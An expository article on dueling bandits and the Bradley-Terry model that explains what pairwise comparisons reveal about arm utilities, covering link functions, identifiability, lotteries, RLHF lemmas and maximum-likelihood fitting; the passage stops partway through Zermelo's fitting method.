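# Learning arm utilities from pairwise preferences: what comparisons reveal and what they leave out

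## What does a learner see when an arm pays a reward, and when two arms are compared?

A multi-armed bandit problem is a model of repeated choice among options whose worth is unknown in advance. The name comes from a gambler who must find the best-paying of several slot machines, or one-armed bandits, while losing money on the others, so the options are called arms. Usually, the learner (the person or algorithm doing the choosing) receives a number after each choice and can average the numbers for each arm. In the preference-based version, or dueling bandit, the learner chooses two arms and finds out only which one won the comparison.

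Comparison data come from chess games, taste tests and clicks on search results. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, describe how such data are used to train language models. People pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward function to the picks. In all these cases, people want to know how good the options are, but the data show only which option won each comparison.

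### One arm, one number

Each of the K arms has a utility mu_i, its average worth, which the learner does not know. In the standard problem, the stochastic bandit, the learner pulls one arm per round and receives a scalar reward equal to mu_i plus random noise with mean zero. After n pulls of arm i, the learner can estimate mu_i by the sample mean of the n rewards. If a single reward has standard deviation sigma, the sample mean has standard error sigma/sqrt(n), so halving the error takes four times as many pulls. With sigma = 1, the standard error is 0.1 after 100 pulls and 0.01 after 10,000. The estimate uses only rewards from arm i and is on the same scale as those rewards.

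Regret measures how well the learner does. It is the utility lost by playing the chosen arms instead of the best one, summed over rounds. Pulling a doubtful arm may add regret, but a learner that never pulls it cannot tell whether it was the best. Many algorithms settle this trade-off with the standard error itself. Ailon, Karnin and Joachims (2014), in *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits*, write out a well-known rule of this type, UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), for rewards between 0 and 1. In round t it plays the arm with the largest value of

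sample mean of arm i + sqrt((alpha + 2) ln(t) / (2 n_i)),

where n_i counts the pulls of arm i so far and alpha is a constant chosen beforehand. An arm can score high because it has paid well, or because so few pulls stand behind its mean that it might still turn out to be good.

### Two arms, one answer

When two arms are compared, the learner picks arms i and j in each round and shows them to a judge, such as a taster or a person clicking on search results. The learner sees only which one the judge prefers, not a numerical reward for either. The win probability p_ij is the chance that the judge prefers arm i to arm j in one comparison. With ties excluded, p_ji = 1 - p_ij.

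Win probabilities are easy to estimate. In their survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018) start from a table of win probabilities for every pair of arms. They estimate the probability that arm i beats arm j by the share of comparisons between the two that i has won, with a confidence interval around it. The table contains no utilities, and it may not even give a consistent ranking, because A may usually beat B, B usually beat C, and C usually beat A. To infer utilities from win probabilities, the learner has to assume something about how the two are related.

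The usual assumption is a link function F, an increasing function that turns a utility difference into a win probability:

p_ij = F(mu_i - mu_j), with F(0) = 1/2 and F(-x) = 1 - F(x).

Equal arms win half the time each, and swapping the arms swaps the odds. The Bradley-Terry model is the case where F is the logistic curve:

p_ij = 1 / (1 + exp(-(mu_i - mu_j)/s)).

The noise scale s sets how large a utility difference must be before preferences become reliable. With s = 1, an arm whose utility is higher by 1 wins about 73% of comparisons.

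Many authors write the same model with positive "strengths" instead of utilities. With g_i = exp(mu_i/s), the formula becomes p_ij = g_i/(g_i + g_j). The notation can be confusing because *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, by Yue, Broder and colleagues, uses mu for the strengths, so mu in that paper is the exponential of a utility.

For example, if arms A, B and C have utilities 0, 1 and 3 and the noise scale is 1, their strengths are 1, 2.72 and 20.1. B beats A with probability 2.72/3.72 = 0.731, C beats B with probability 0.881, and C beats A with probability 0.953. The utility gap between B and C is twice the gap between A and B, but the win probability rises only from 0.731 to 0.881 because the logistic curve flattens as it nears 1.

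The learner still earns utility in every round, although it never sees any. In the formulation of Ailon and colleagues it earns the average utility of the two arms it shows, and its average regret is the shortfall against the best arm:

average regret of a round = mu_best - (mu_i + mu_j)/2.

Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, keep this definition, with Bradley-Terry answers, and set beside it a weak regret that charges only for the better of the two arms. For A, B and C the definitions give:

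| Arms shown | Chance that the better arm wins | Average regret | Weak regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.731 | 2.5 | 2 |
| A and C | 0.953 | 1.5 | 0 |
| B and C | 0.881 | 1 | 0 |
| C and C | (0.5, a coin flip) | 0 | 0 |

The situation in the last row arises only with comparisons. A reward learner can keep measuring the best arm by playing it, without adding regret. A preference learner that compares C, the best arm, with itself also adds no regret, but it learns nothing because each copy is equally likely to win. Under average regret, with a single best arm, every informative round adds regret. Under weak regret, the learner can keep comparing C with the other arms without adding any.

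Some papers measure regret in win probability instead of utility. *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue and Joachims, 2009) defines the regret of each chosen arm as the amount by which the best arm's probability of beating it exceeds one half. In the example, this is 0.453 for A and 0.381 for B, where the utility losses are 3 and 2. A's regret is therefore 1.5 times B's in utility but only about 1.2 times B's in win probability. The advantage of win-probability regret is that the learner can estimate it directly from comparisons, without a link, but it does not measure lost utility, so bounds on it are not directly comparable to bounds on utility regret.

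### Where the models came from

The idea of getting a scale from comparisons is older than bandit research. In 1927 the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone wanted to measure qualities such as the excellence of handwriting, which have no physical measure. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, he supposed that each specimen produces a reaction in the observer that varies from one occasion to the next, with a normal distribution along a psychological scale. The observer reports whichever specimen stands higher at that moment. In the simplest case, where the fluctuations are equal and uncorrelated, the share of judgments in favor of one specimen gives the distance between the two in units of the fluctuations' spread. Thurstone acknowledged that this unit is a convention and that the origin of the scale is arbitrary.

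Ernst Zermelo first published the logistic version in the late 1920s as a way to rate chess tournament players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, according to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*. Bradley came to it from taste tests. In *Paired Comparisons* (1982), he recalls an interest in experiments with no natural measuring scale, where tasters tire quickly and do better with a few samples at a time. In a small example from 1952, two judges compared roast pork from hogs on three diets, five times per pair. One judge preferred the first diet in one of its ten comparisons, and the other preferred it in seven of ten. Pooling their answers makes the diets look nearly alike, although neither judge's own answers do.

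Thurstone's normal curve and the logistic curve are hard to tell apart in practice. If the difference between two reactions has a standard deviation of 1.7, Thurstone's model gives probabilities of 0.722, 0.880 and 0.961 for the three pairs above, while the logistic model gives 0.731, 0.881 and 0.953. Bradley compares the choice between them to the choice between logits and probits in biological assay, and cites a test on typewriter carbon papers in which the two models gave very similar results.

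Yue and Joachims named the Dueling Bandits Problem in 2009. Their learner was a search engine. A user can't tell it that a page of results is worth 5.6, but it can interleave two rankings on one page and record which one gets more clicks. Yue and Joachims assumed a hidden value function and a link function, such as the logistic, that turns values into win probabilities. At about the same time, Yue and colleagues studied K separate arms without a utility scale. They assumed instead that the arms have an order and that the win probabilities have some regularity.

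Ailon and colleagues then connected the comparison problem to the reward problem by scoring the learner on the arms' utilities. Their main link is linear rather than logistic. With utilities between 0 and 1, an arm of utility u beats an arm of utility v with probability (1 + u - v)/2. In their model, u and v are fresh random draws in each round, and the choice depends on those draws. Because the link is linear, averaging over the draws gives the same formula with mu_i and mu_j in place of u and v. This generally isn't true of a curved link such as the logistic. The Bradley-Terry formula above uses the average utilities.

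### Turning rewards into comparisons

Rewards are richer data than comparisons, because a learner that sees rewards can turn them into comparisons. It pulls arms i and j once each and records only which reward is larger. If the two rewards have independent noise from the same Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with scale s, the resulting comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Normal noise gives Thurstone's model. Anything a learner could do with these comparisons, it could therefore also do with the rewards that produced them.

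A learner cannot recover the two rewards from the result of a comparison. If C beat B, the rewards may have been 3.2 and 0.9, or -39 and -40. *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback* (2026) describes the feedback in a related problem as a 1-bit, nonlinear transformation of the information the learner would get from seeing both values.

Ailon and colleagues reduce dueling bandits to "cardinal" bandits, which have numerical rewards, but their reduction does not recover the arms' own rewards from comparisons. One of their algorithms, Doubler, draws one arm of each pair from a fixed list of opponents and lets an ordinary bandit algorithm choose the other, giving it a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Under the linear link, the average reward for choosing arm i is (1 + mu_i - m)/2, where m is the average utility of the opponents. This is highest for the arm with the highest utility,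 so the ordinary algorithm learns to favor that arm. But these rewards depend on m, which the learner does not know, and they are not the rewards that arm i itself would have given.

The argument also assumes that the reward and the comparison come from the same underlying measurement. *Fusing Reward and Dueling Feedback in Stochastic Bandits* (2025) drops this assumption. In its model, each arm has a mean reward and each pair has a win probability, and the only connection is that the arm with the higher mean wins more than half the time. A learner that knew every mean exactly would know that C tends to beat A, but not whether it does so 60% or 99% of the time, so it could not simulate the comparison. The assumption is also doubtful for people, whose ratings and choices may not measure the same thing.

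### What goes missing, and who needs it

"Comparisons carry less information" can mean two things, and they call for different remedies.

A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the data determines it uniquely, so that a learner with unlimited data could find it. The absolute level of the utilities is not identifiable from comparisons. Adding 10 to the utilities of A, B and C leaves every win probability unchanged, because the formula uses only differences between utilities. For this reason, *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) requires the utilities to sum to zero, a convention that no data could confirm or refute. This problem does not arise with rewards, because each mu_i is the mean of something the learner observes.

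Other facts are identifiable, but estimating them precisely takes many comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model with s known to be 1, the difference between C and A is the logarithm of the odds that C wins. The true difference is 3, so C should win about 95 of a hundred comparisons. If it wins 93, the estimated difference is 2.6, and if it wins 97, the estimate is 3.5. More comparisons make the estimate more precise, but no number of them can show whether A is worth 0 or 10.

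How much either loss matters depends on what the learner needs to find. It may need only the best arm (C), the ranking (C, then B, then A), or every utility (0, 1 and 3). The utilities determine the ranking, and the ranking determines the best arm, but the reverse is not true. For example, utilities of 0, 2.9 and 3 give the same ranking as 0, 1 and 3. Busa-Fekete and colleagues distinguish two versions of the search for the best arm. If the learner is minimizing regret, the penalty for a comparison depends on which arms it shows, but if it only has to name the best arm at the end, the penalty is the same for every comparison.

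Finding a nearly best arm can take far fewer comparisons than ranking all the arms approximately correctly. Suppose the learner assumes no link function, only that when i ranks above j and j above k, arm i beats k by at least as wide a margin as i beats j or j beats k. Busa-Fekete and colleagues report that, for a fixed tolerance, a number of comparisons proportional to K is then enough to find a nearly best arm, while an approximately correct ranking can take a number proportional to K squared. For a hundred arms, that means hundreds of comparisons versus many thousands, ignoring constants.

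If the arm with the higher utility in each pair wins more than half the time, unlimited comparisons would reveal the whole ranking, so precision is the only problem in finding the best arm or the ranking. Estimating the utilities themselves also raises the identifiability problem.

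## What can comparisons never reveal about the utilities?

Suppose the learner has made enough comparisons to know every win probability exactly. In the earlier example with arms A, B and C, B beats A with probability 0.731, C beats B with probability 0.881 and C beats A with probability 0.953. The true utilities are 0, 1 and 3, but the learner knows only the probabilities, and more comparisons would only confirm them. Which other utilities fit these probabilities equally well?

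What comparisons can never reveal depends on what the learner can assume about the link function, which turns utility differences into win probabilities. Economists classify utility functions by which transformations leave the data unchanged. *Choice-based cardinal utility* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2016) calls a utility function ordinal if any increasing transformation of it would serve equally well, and cardinal if only a change of zero point and unit would, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

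### What each assumption about the link identifies

| What the learner assumes | What the comparisons fix | Utilities that fit as well as (0, 1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| No noise: the better arm always wins | The order of the arms | (0, 2.9, 3) |
| Noise, with an unknown increasing link | The order of the arms and of the utility differences | (0, 1, 2.2) |
| A link of known shape, with unknown noise scale | The utilities up to shift and unit | (5, 7, 11) |
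| A fully known link | The utilities up to shift | (10, 11, 13) |
| For contrast: scalar rewards, no link | The utilities themselves | None |

Without noise, comparing arms i and j shows only the sign of mu_i - mu_j. A strictly increasing transformation of the utilities changes none of these signs, so any two sets of utilities that rank the arms in the same order give the same answers.

With an unknown increasing link, p_ij exceeds p_kl exactly when mu_i - mu_j exceeds mu_k - mu_l, so the win probabilities rank the utility differences. They determine nothing more, because any other utilities whose differences come in the same order can produce the same win probabilities. The link that does this is an increasing curve drawn through the old win probabilities plotted against the new differences.

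When p_ij = F((mu_i - mu_j)/s) and the learner knows the shape F but not the noise scale s, inverting F gives (mu_i - mu_j)/s for every pair. These values stay the same if we add a constant to all the utilities or multiply the utilities and s by the same positive number, so comparisons can't reveal the utilities' zero point or unit. They can reveal ratios of differences, for example that C is twice as far above B as B is above A.

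If the learner also knows s, inverting F gives mu_i - mu_j itself. Two sets of utilities with the same differences can differ only by a constant added to every utility.

A judge who sometimes errs therefore tells the learner more than one who never does. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) makes the same point about people who compare sequences of behavior: their answers carry cardinal information about the rewards when they contain logistic noise, but only ordinal information when they are noiseless. The philosopher Donald Davidson and the economist Jacob Marschak had already observed in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (1958) that a person will always take six cents over five, and will always take a large sum over nothing. Both choices have probability 1, so if equal probabilities meant equal utility differences,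 the extra cent would be worth as much as the large sum. Their theory therefore leaves out pairs in which one option always wins.

Statisticians who fit these models remove the remaining freedom by convention. When only the level is free, requiring the utilities to sum to zero is enough. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues make this assumption in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), as do Vojnović and Yun in *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017). Statisticians need a second convention when the noise scale is also unknown. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) models crowdworkers of unknown reliability by multiplying the reward differences by each worker's competency. Doubling every reward and halving every competency would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so the fitting algorithm recenters the rewards after each iteration, rescales them to a root-mean-square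 of 1, and adjusts the competencies to compensate.

Information about the level and the unit has to come from a different kind of question. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses the probability that a single response's utility exceeds each of two fixed thresholds. If that utility is normal with mean r and standard deviation d, the probability of exceeding a threshold t depends on (r - t)/d, so the two thresholds give two equations for r and d.

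So far we have assumed the learner knows the win probability of every pair. If it has compared only some pairs, what it can learn also depends on the comparison graph, whose nodes are arms and whose edges join arms that have been compared. Under a known link, utility differences add up along a path, so if C is 2 above B and B is 1 above A, then C is 3 above A, even if C and A have never been compared. Shah and colleagues therefore need only a connected graph. If the graph is split into two disconnected pieces, all the utilities in one piece can shift by the same amount without changing the win probability of any compared pair.

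Even when the link is unknown, two arms that have never been compared with each other can be ranked if both have been compared with a third. *Time will tell* (2018) points out that when choices depend on utility differences, the better arm is the one that beats the third more often. Noiseless comparisons do not always allow this, because if A and C both always beat B, the results don't show which of A and C is better.

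### Two links that give the same win probabilities

The second row of the table lists the utilities (0, 1, 2.2) as a fit. They fit with a link that rises in straight lines from 0.5 at a difference of 0 to 0.731 at 1, 0.881 at 1.2 and 0.953 at 2.2, then keeps rising toward 1. At a negative difference, the link equals 1 minus its value at the matching positive difference.

| Comparison | Win probability | Difference under the logistic link | Difference under the second link |
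|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 0.731 | 1 | 1 |
| C over B | 0.881 | 2 | 1.2 |
| C over A | 0.953 | 3 | 2.2 |

No comparison among the three arms could tell the two links apart. But suppose the learner has to choose between B for certain and a lottery with a 40% chance of C and a 60% chance of A. B is worth 1 under either link. Under the logistic link, the lottery is worth 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so the learner should take it. Under the second link, the lottery is worth 0.4 × 2.2 = 0.88, so the learner should take B.

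The lottery is exactly as good as B when the chance of C equals

(mu_B - mu_A) / (mu_C - mu_A),

which is 0.33 for the first set of utilities and 0.45 for the second. Because this is a ratio of differences, the level and the unit cancel. A learner that knows the shape of the link can therefore evaluate every lottery over the arms, even without the noise scale.

A learner with an unknown link can evaluate some lotteries. Baccelli and Mongin discuss an argument from the postwar debate on expected utility that a preference between even-chance lotteries amounts to a ranking of utility differences. Here, an even chance of C or A beats B when (mu_C + mu_A)/2 > mu_B, or equivalently when mu_C - mu_B > mu_B - mu_A. The learner can tell that this holds because C beats B with probability 0.881, more than the 0.731 with which B beats A. But the win probabilities are not enough to evaluate the 40% lottery.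 Davidson and Marschak give similar inequalities for three alternatives. If A is at 0 and C is at 1, the inequalities allow B to be anywhere between 0 and 1/2.

The second link is admittedly unusual. Its slope jumps from 0.23 to 0.75 when the difference passes 1, whereas the logistic and normal curves are steepest at zero and flatten from there. Suppose the learner rules out such links by assuming that the slope never increases as the difference grows. With A at 0 and B at 1, the three probabilities then imply that C is between about 2.65 and 4.09. The 40% lottery now beats B for every value of C in that range. But a lottery with a 30% chance of C could be worth anything from 0.79 to 1.23, so the learner still could not tell whether it beats B.

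### What more arms add

If we add an arm D with a utility of 2, then under the logistic link B beats A, D beats B and C beats D, each with probability 0.731. Equal win probabilities mean equal differences in utility under any increasing link, so the learner can conclude that the four arms are evenly spaced without knowing the link's shape. C is then three times as far above A as B is, and the second link no longer fits.

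Arms are seldom placed so conveniently, but a dense enough set of arms works just as well. The learner looks for an arm that beats A as often as C beats it. Davidson and Marschak call this a stochastic midpoint, and its utility must lie halfway between those of A and C. The learner then finds the midpoint of each half, then of each quarter, and so on. Suppose A is at 0, C is at 1, and B is at 1/3. Comparing B with the first midpoint shows that it is below 1/2, the second comparison shows that it is above 1/4, and the third shows that it is below 3/8. Each step halves the interval containing B, so ten steps locate B to within a thousandth of the distance from A to C.

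Gerard Debreu gave general conditions for this kind of measurement in 1958, in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility*. Ryan (2015), in *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets*, restates them as two axioms. The first, the quadruple condition, requires that i beats j at least as often as k beats l if and only if i beats k at least as often as j beats l. In terms of utility differences, these two comparisons are the same inequality with its terms rearranged. The second axiom, solvability, requires that the options leave no gaps. If option a beats b with probability at least q and beats c with probability at most q, then a must beat some option with probability exactly q. Under these axioms, there is a utility function whose differences have the same order as the win probabilities. Davidson and Marschak, who give a slightly different version of the conditions, note that this function is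 unique up to shift and unit.

Solvability is a strong condition. A taster who can mix two syrups in any proportion may have enough options to meet it, but a learner with ten fixed arms does not. Where it holds, the learner can also recover the shape of the link by plotting win probabilities against the utilities it has found, although the unit of utility remains arbitrary.

Research on ordinal embedding reaches a similar result for points in space, using answers to questions such as "Is point A closer to B or to C?" *Lens depth function and k-relative neighborhood graph* (2016) reports that for points on a line, the full set of answers fixes the positions in the limit, up to moving, stretching or flipping the line. *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling* (2026) notes that the known proofs need points that are dense in some open region, and *Convergence rates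 for ordinal embedding* (2019) proves optimal bounds on how fast the positions converge in one dimension. Arms on a utility scale are points on a line. A win probability closer to one half means a smaller difference in utility, so the learner can answer these questions by comparing win probabilities. The preferences also show which arm has the higher utility, which rules out the flipped version.

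Even comparisons among a dense set of arms cannot test the assumption that the utilities in the link are the ones to average when evaluating a lottery. The Bradley-Terry strengths (1, 2.72 and 20.1 for A, B and C) give the same win probabilities through ratios instead of differences. But for a lottery with a 10% chance of C and a 90% chance of A, averaging utilities puts the lottery well below B (0.3 against 1), while averaging strengths puts it slightly above B (2.91 against 2.72). Baccelli and Mongin would call the utilities "relatively cardinal", meaning unique up to shift and unit only within a chosen form of representation. Comparisons among sure options cannot show which form is right for lotteries.

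Davidson and Marschak propose a check that includes the lotteries among the options. If the utilities are the right quantity to average, an even-chance wager between a and b should be a stochastic midpoint, meaning that a beats the wager exactly as often as the wager beats b.

### When pairs do not share a link

Every row of the table assumes that the same link applies to all pairs. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) examines a model without this assumption, in which the log-odds that i beats j equal an attention multiplier times the utility difference, plus a default, which is a bias toward one option regardless of its worth. If the multiplier and the default can both vary from pair to pair, any utilities fit the data. For example, suppose A, B and C are assigned utilities 3, 1 and 0, the reverse of their true order, and the observed log-odds of B over A are 1. With a multiplier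 of 1, the utility difference contributes -2, so a default of 3 in favor of B gives the observed value.

If there are no defaults but the multipliers still vary, comparisons reveal the order of the arms but not the differences between their utilities. The utilities (0, 2.9, 3) then fit the data with multipliers of about 0.34 for B against A, 20 for C against B and 1 for C against A. The learner is in the same position as in the first row of the table, although its data are noisy. More comparisons of the same kind, a Bayesian prior or a larger model cannot solve the problem by themselves, because the competing explanations predict identical data.

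### The missing level

Even when the link is fully known, comparisons do not determine the level of the utilities. Gajane and Urvoy (2015) give a simple example in *Utility-based Dueling Bandits as a Partial Monitoring Game*. In each round, every arm has a gain of 0 or 1. The learner picks two arms and earns the average of their gains, but it sees only a win, a loss or a tie. Every comparison is a tie if all arms have a gain of 0, and also if all arms have a gain of 1. The learner's observations are identical in these two cases, although it earns nothing in the first and the maximum in the second.

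Gajane and Urvoy use the example to show that no weighted combination of the feedback can reproduce the gains, which FeedExp3, an early algorithm for games with incomplete feedback, requires. They also show why not knowing the gains' absolute level does little harm to a learner minimizing regret. With gains of 0 and 1, a win means the first arm's gain was 1 higher than the second's, a loss means it was 1 lower, and a tie means the two were equal. The learner can therefore estimate how much better one pair of arms is than another, and regret depends only on such differences. Gajane and Urvoy classify the game as "easy", with regret that grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds.

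In the ordinary bandit problem, the learner sees the gain of the arm it pulls, so one pull is enough to tell the all-zeros case from the all-ones case. If the rewards are noisy, the sample mean of each arm approaches mu_i, which gives the level, the differences and the unit. The learner needs no link function and only has to know that the noise averages to zero. A comparison learner measures differences relative to the noise, so it must know the shape of the noise to convert win probabilities into differences.

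The level of the utilities would remain unknown even if each comparison returned more information. Shah and colleagues also consider a judge who reports a noisy number for the difference between two items, for example that C is better than A by 3.1. Averaging many reports would give the differences exactly, but the learner would still not know whether A is worth 0 or 10.

### When the learner chooses between lotteries

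In reinforcement learning, a learner takes actions that move it between states, often at random, and looks for the best policy, a rule for choosing actions. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) studies learners that see preferences between trajectories (sequences of states and actions) instead of rewards. Its method estimates rewards and passes them to an ordinary reward-based algorithm. When earlier answers leave a new trajectory's reward too uncertain, the method has the judge compare that trajectory many times with one fixed trajectory, then inverts the link to get the reward difference. Otherwise it estimates the difference from the earlier answers. Apart from small errors, every estimate is off by the same constant, which does not change which policy is best.

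The method needs a known link function whose slope stays above a positive constant over the range of possible utility differences. Two lemmas in the paper show what can go wrong without this.

By Lemma 2, the best policy can be indeterminate when the link is unknown, even if there are only two candidate links. The proof uses a start state and three end states, s1, s2 and s3. A judge prefers s1 to s2 with probability 0.7, s2 to s3 with probability 0.8, and s1 to s3 with probability 0.903. The logistic link fits these probabilities with utilities of 0.847, 0 and -1.386. The other candidate link is piecewise linear, with slope 1 up to a utility difference of 0.3 and slope 0.516 beyond it, and it fits the same probabilities with utilities of 0.2, 0 and -0.3.

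From the start state, action b leads to s2 for certain, and action a leads to s1 with probability 0.61 and to s3 with probability 0.39. The value of b is 0 under both links. For a the values are

logistic link: 0.61 × 0.847 - 0.39 × 1.386 = -0.024
other link: 0.61 × 0.2 - 0.39 × 0.3 = 0.005,

so b is better under the logistic link and a is better under the other. (The printed proof has 0.61 and 0.39 the other way round, which makes b better under both links.) The learner could know all the win probabilities and all the transition probabilities and still not know which action to take. The margins are thin, and the example works only if the chance of reaching s1 is between about 0.60 and 0.62. But neither link has an odd shape, since both flatten as the difference grows.

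Lemma 3 concerns links whose slope has no lower bound. Its example is the noiseless judge, whose link is a step function, flat except for a jump at zero. The judge always prefers s1 to s2, s2 to s3 and s1 to s3. Action b again leads to s2, and action a now leads to s1 or s3 with equal chances. The judge's answers fit utilities of 0.5, 0 and -1 for s1, s2 and s3, which make a worth -0.25, less than b's 0. They also fit utilities of 1, 0 and -0.5, in which case a is worth 0.25 and is the better action.

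*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) has a similar example, in which a safe action gives a reward of 0 and a risky one gives either -10 or some positive reward, with equal chances. The risky action is better on average only if the positive reward is more than 10, but noiseless comparisons of the outcomes give the same results whether it is 1 or 1,000.

Lemma 3 is worded more broadly than its example. When the link is known, only a truly flat stretch can make utility differences unidentifiable. A link that is nearly flat in places but still increasing can be inverted, so unlimited data would reveal the differences. Estimating them takes many comparisons when the slope is small. In Wang and colleagues' guarantee, the number of comparisons grows with the inverse square of the slope's lower bound.

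### Why the best arm is still identifiable

These lemmas are consistent with the table, where every row fixes at least the order of the arms and therefore the best arm. A bandit learner chooses among the arms it compares, whereas the learner in the lemmas compares end states but chooses between actions, and an action can be a lottery over end states. The judge never compares these lotteries, because Wang and colleagues allow only comparisons of trajectories that have occurred. If the three end states were the arms of a bandit, s1 would be the best arm under both links.

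This relies on the link acting on the arms' average utilities, as it does in the Bradley-Terry formula above. Suppose instead that the two actions of Lemma 2 are arms, and that the judge sees one random outcome from each. Arm a then beats arm b with probability 0.61 × 0.7 + 0.39 × 0.2 = 0.505, even though its average utility is lower under the logistic link. In the example of Lemma 3, a wins exactly half the time, whichever arm is better. Neither can happen with the linear link of Ailon and colleagues.

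## How does the Bradley-Terry model make the utilities recoverable?

The Bradley-Terry model makes utility differences recoverable because it relates them to preference probabilities through a known function, the logistic curve, which the learner can invert. This curve follows from an assumption about the noise in the judge's impressions of the arms.

### From noisy impressions to win probabilities

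As in Thurstone's model, suppose the judge's impression of arm i is mu_i plus fresh, independent noise, and the judge picks the arm with the larger impression. The Bradley-Terry model replaces Thurstone's normal noise with Gumbel noise of scale s, which is at most x with probability exp(-exp(-x/s)). This noise has a mean of about 0.58s instead of zero, but the mean is the same for every arm, so it cancels in a comparison.

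With strengths g_i = exp(mu_i/s), the probability that the impression of arm i is at most x is

exp(-exp(-(x - mu_i)/s)) = exp(-g_i exp(-x/s)).

Differentiating gives the density of the impression at x:

(g_i/s) exp(-x/s) exp(-g_i exp(-x/s)).

Arm i wins with an impression of x if the impression of arm j is below x. We therefore multiply the density for arm i by the probability that arm j's impression is at most x. The exponents add, and the product is

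(g_i/s) exp(-x/s) exp(-(g_i + g_j) exp(-x/s)).

This equals g_i/(g_i + g_j) times the density of an impression with strength g_i + g_j. Any density integrates to 1, so integrating over x gives p_ij = g_i/(g_i + g_j), which is the Bradley-Terry formula.

Hamilton and colleagues trace this derivation to a 1967 paper by Thompson and Singh, who also gave a psychological reason for choosing between the two kinds of noise. An impression has an approximately normal distribution if it is the average of many small stimuli, and an approximately Gumbel distribution, for many common kinds of stimuli, if it is the strongest of them.

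In Thurstone's model, each impression has independent normal noise with standard deviation sigma, so the win probability is Phi((mu_i - mu_j)/(sqrt(2) sigma)), where Phi is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. (Vojnović and Yun print 2 sigma in the denominator, but the difference between two independent errors has standard deviation sqrt(2) sigma.) This link is also invertible, so the utilities are recoverable here too.

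Win probabilities can follow a logistic curve even when the noise is not Gumbel. Hamilton and colleagues show that exponential impressions with means g_i and g_j also give p_ij = g_i/(g_i + g_j). Suppose the rewards of A, B and C are exponential with means 1, 2.72 and 20.1, and each comparison shows which reward was larger. The win probabilities are the same as in our example, so a learner using the Bradley-Terry model would recover utilities of 0, 1 and 3, which are the logarithms of the mean rewards. The recovered utilities are mean rewards (up to a constant) only if the noise is additive, as in the Gumbel derivation.

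### Reading utility differences from the odds

The odds of a win are the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing. Under the Bradley-Terry model the odds that i beats j are g_i/g_j, and taking logarithms gives

log(p_ij / (1 - p_ij)) = (mu_i - mu_j)/s.

| Comparison | Win probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 0.7311 | 2.72 | 1 |
| C over B | 0.8808 | 7.39 | 2 |
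| C over A | 0.9526 | 20.09 | 3 |

With s = 1, the last column contains the utility differences. With s = 2, the same probabilities would mean differences of 2, 4 and 6.

The model also reduces the number of unknowns the learner has to estimate. Without a model, K arms have K(K-1)/2 win probabilities, one for each pair. Under the Bradley-Terry model, K-1 utility differences determine all of them. For 100 arms, that is 99 unknowns instead of 4,950. Because differences add up along a chain of comparisons, the learner can skip most pairs as long as the comparison graph is connected.

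The model requires odds to multiply along a chain of comparisons: 2.72 × 7.39 = 20.09. If C beat A only 90% of the time, the odds would be 9, and no utilities would fit all three pairs. The statistician I. J. Good derived the model from this requirement in 1955. Equivalently, every preference cycle must be as likely as its reverse. In the example, the chance that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is 3.05%, and so is the chance of the three opposite results.

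Hamilton and colleagues also describe an argument for the rule by Thomas Jech (1983). Suppose C and A never meet, but both play B. We count C as better than A if C beats B and B beats A, A as better if both results are reversed, and otherwise reserve judgment. The first outcome has probability 0.644 and the second 0.032, which again gives odds of about 20 to 1 in favor of C. Jech called this the only correct way to compare records in an incomplete tournament, a claim that Hamilton and colleagues find "a little bold". The real odds between C and A may differ from this indirect calculation.

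A learner can test the multiplication rule only if its comparison graph contains a loop. If it has compared only K-1 pairs that connect all K arms, the graph has no loop, and whatever the win probabilities for those pairs are, as long as they lie strictly between 0 and 1, some set of utilities fits them. The model's predictions for the other pairs then depend entirely on the untested rule.

### Fitting the utilities to a finite record

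Observed win shares rarely satisfy the multiplication rule exactly, even when the model is true. Suppose the learner compares each pair 100 times. B beats A 73 times, C beats B 88 times and C beats A 95 times. The log-odds are 0.995, 1.992 and 2.944, but the first two add up to 2.987, not 2.944. The learner needs one set of utilities that takes account of all three results.

The usual solution is maximum likelihood, which picks the utilities that make the observed results most probable. If w_ij is the number of times i beat j, the log-likelihood is

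the sum over all ordered pairs (i, j) of w_ij log p_ij.

Let n_ij be the number of times the learner compared i with j. With s = 1, the derivative with respect to mu_i is

(total wins of arm i) - (sum over j of n_ij p_ij),

which is the arm's actual wins minus the wins the model expects. At the maximum, the two are equal for every arm. The log-likelihood is concave in the utilities, so a search that keeps climbing cannot get stuck on a lower peak.

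The estimate therefore depends only on each arm's total wins and on how often each pair was compared. Reversing a cycle of results (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) changes no totals, so the estimate stays the same. Hamilton and colleagues report a converse from 1963: if the win totals contain all the information in the data about the strengths, the model must be Bradley-Terry. They also argue for the model using entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Among all tables of win probabilities that match the observed win totals, the Bradley-Terry table has the highest entropy, so in that sense it assumes the least beyond the data.

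Zermelo's original fitting method works with strengths:

1. Count the wins of each arm. Here A has 32, B has 85 and C has 183.
2. Set every strength to 1.
3. Divide each arm's wins by the sum, over its opponents, of n_ij/(g_i + g_j). For A this gives 32/(100/2 + 100/2) = 0.32. The new strengths of B and C are 0.85 and 1.83.
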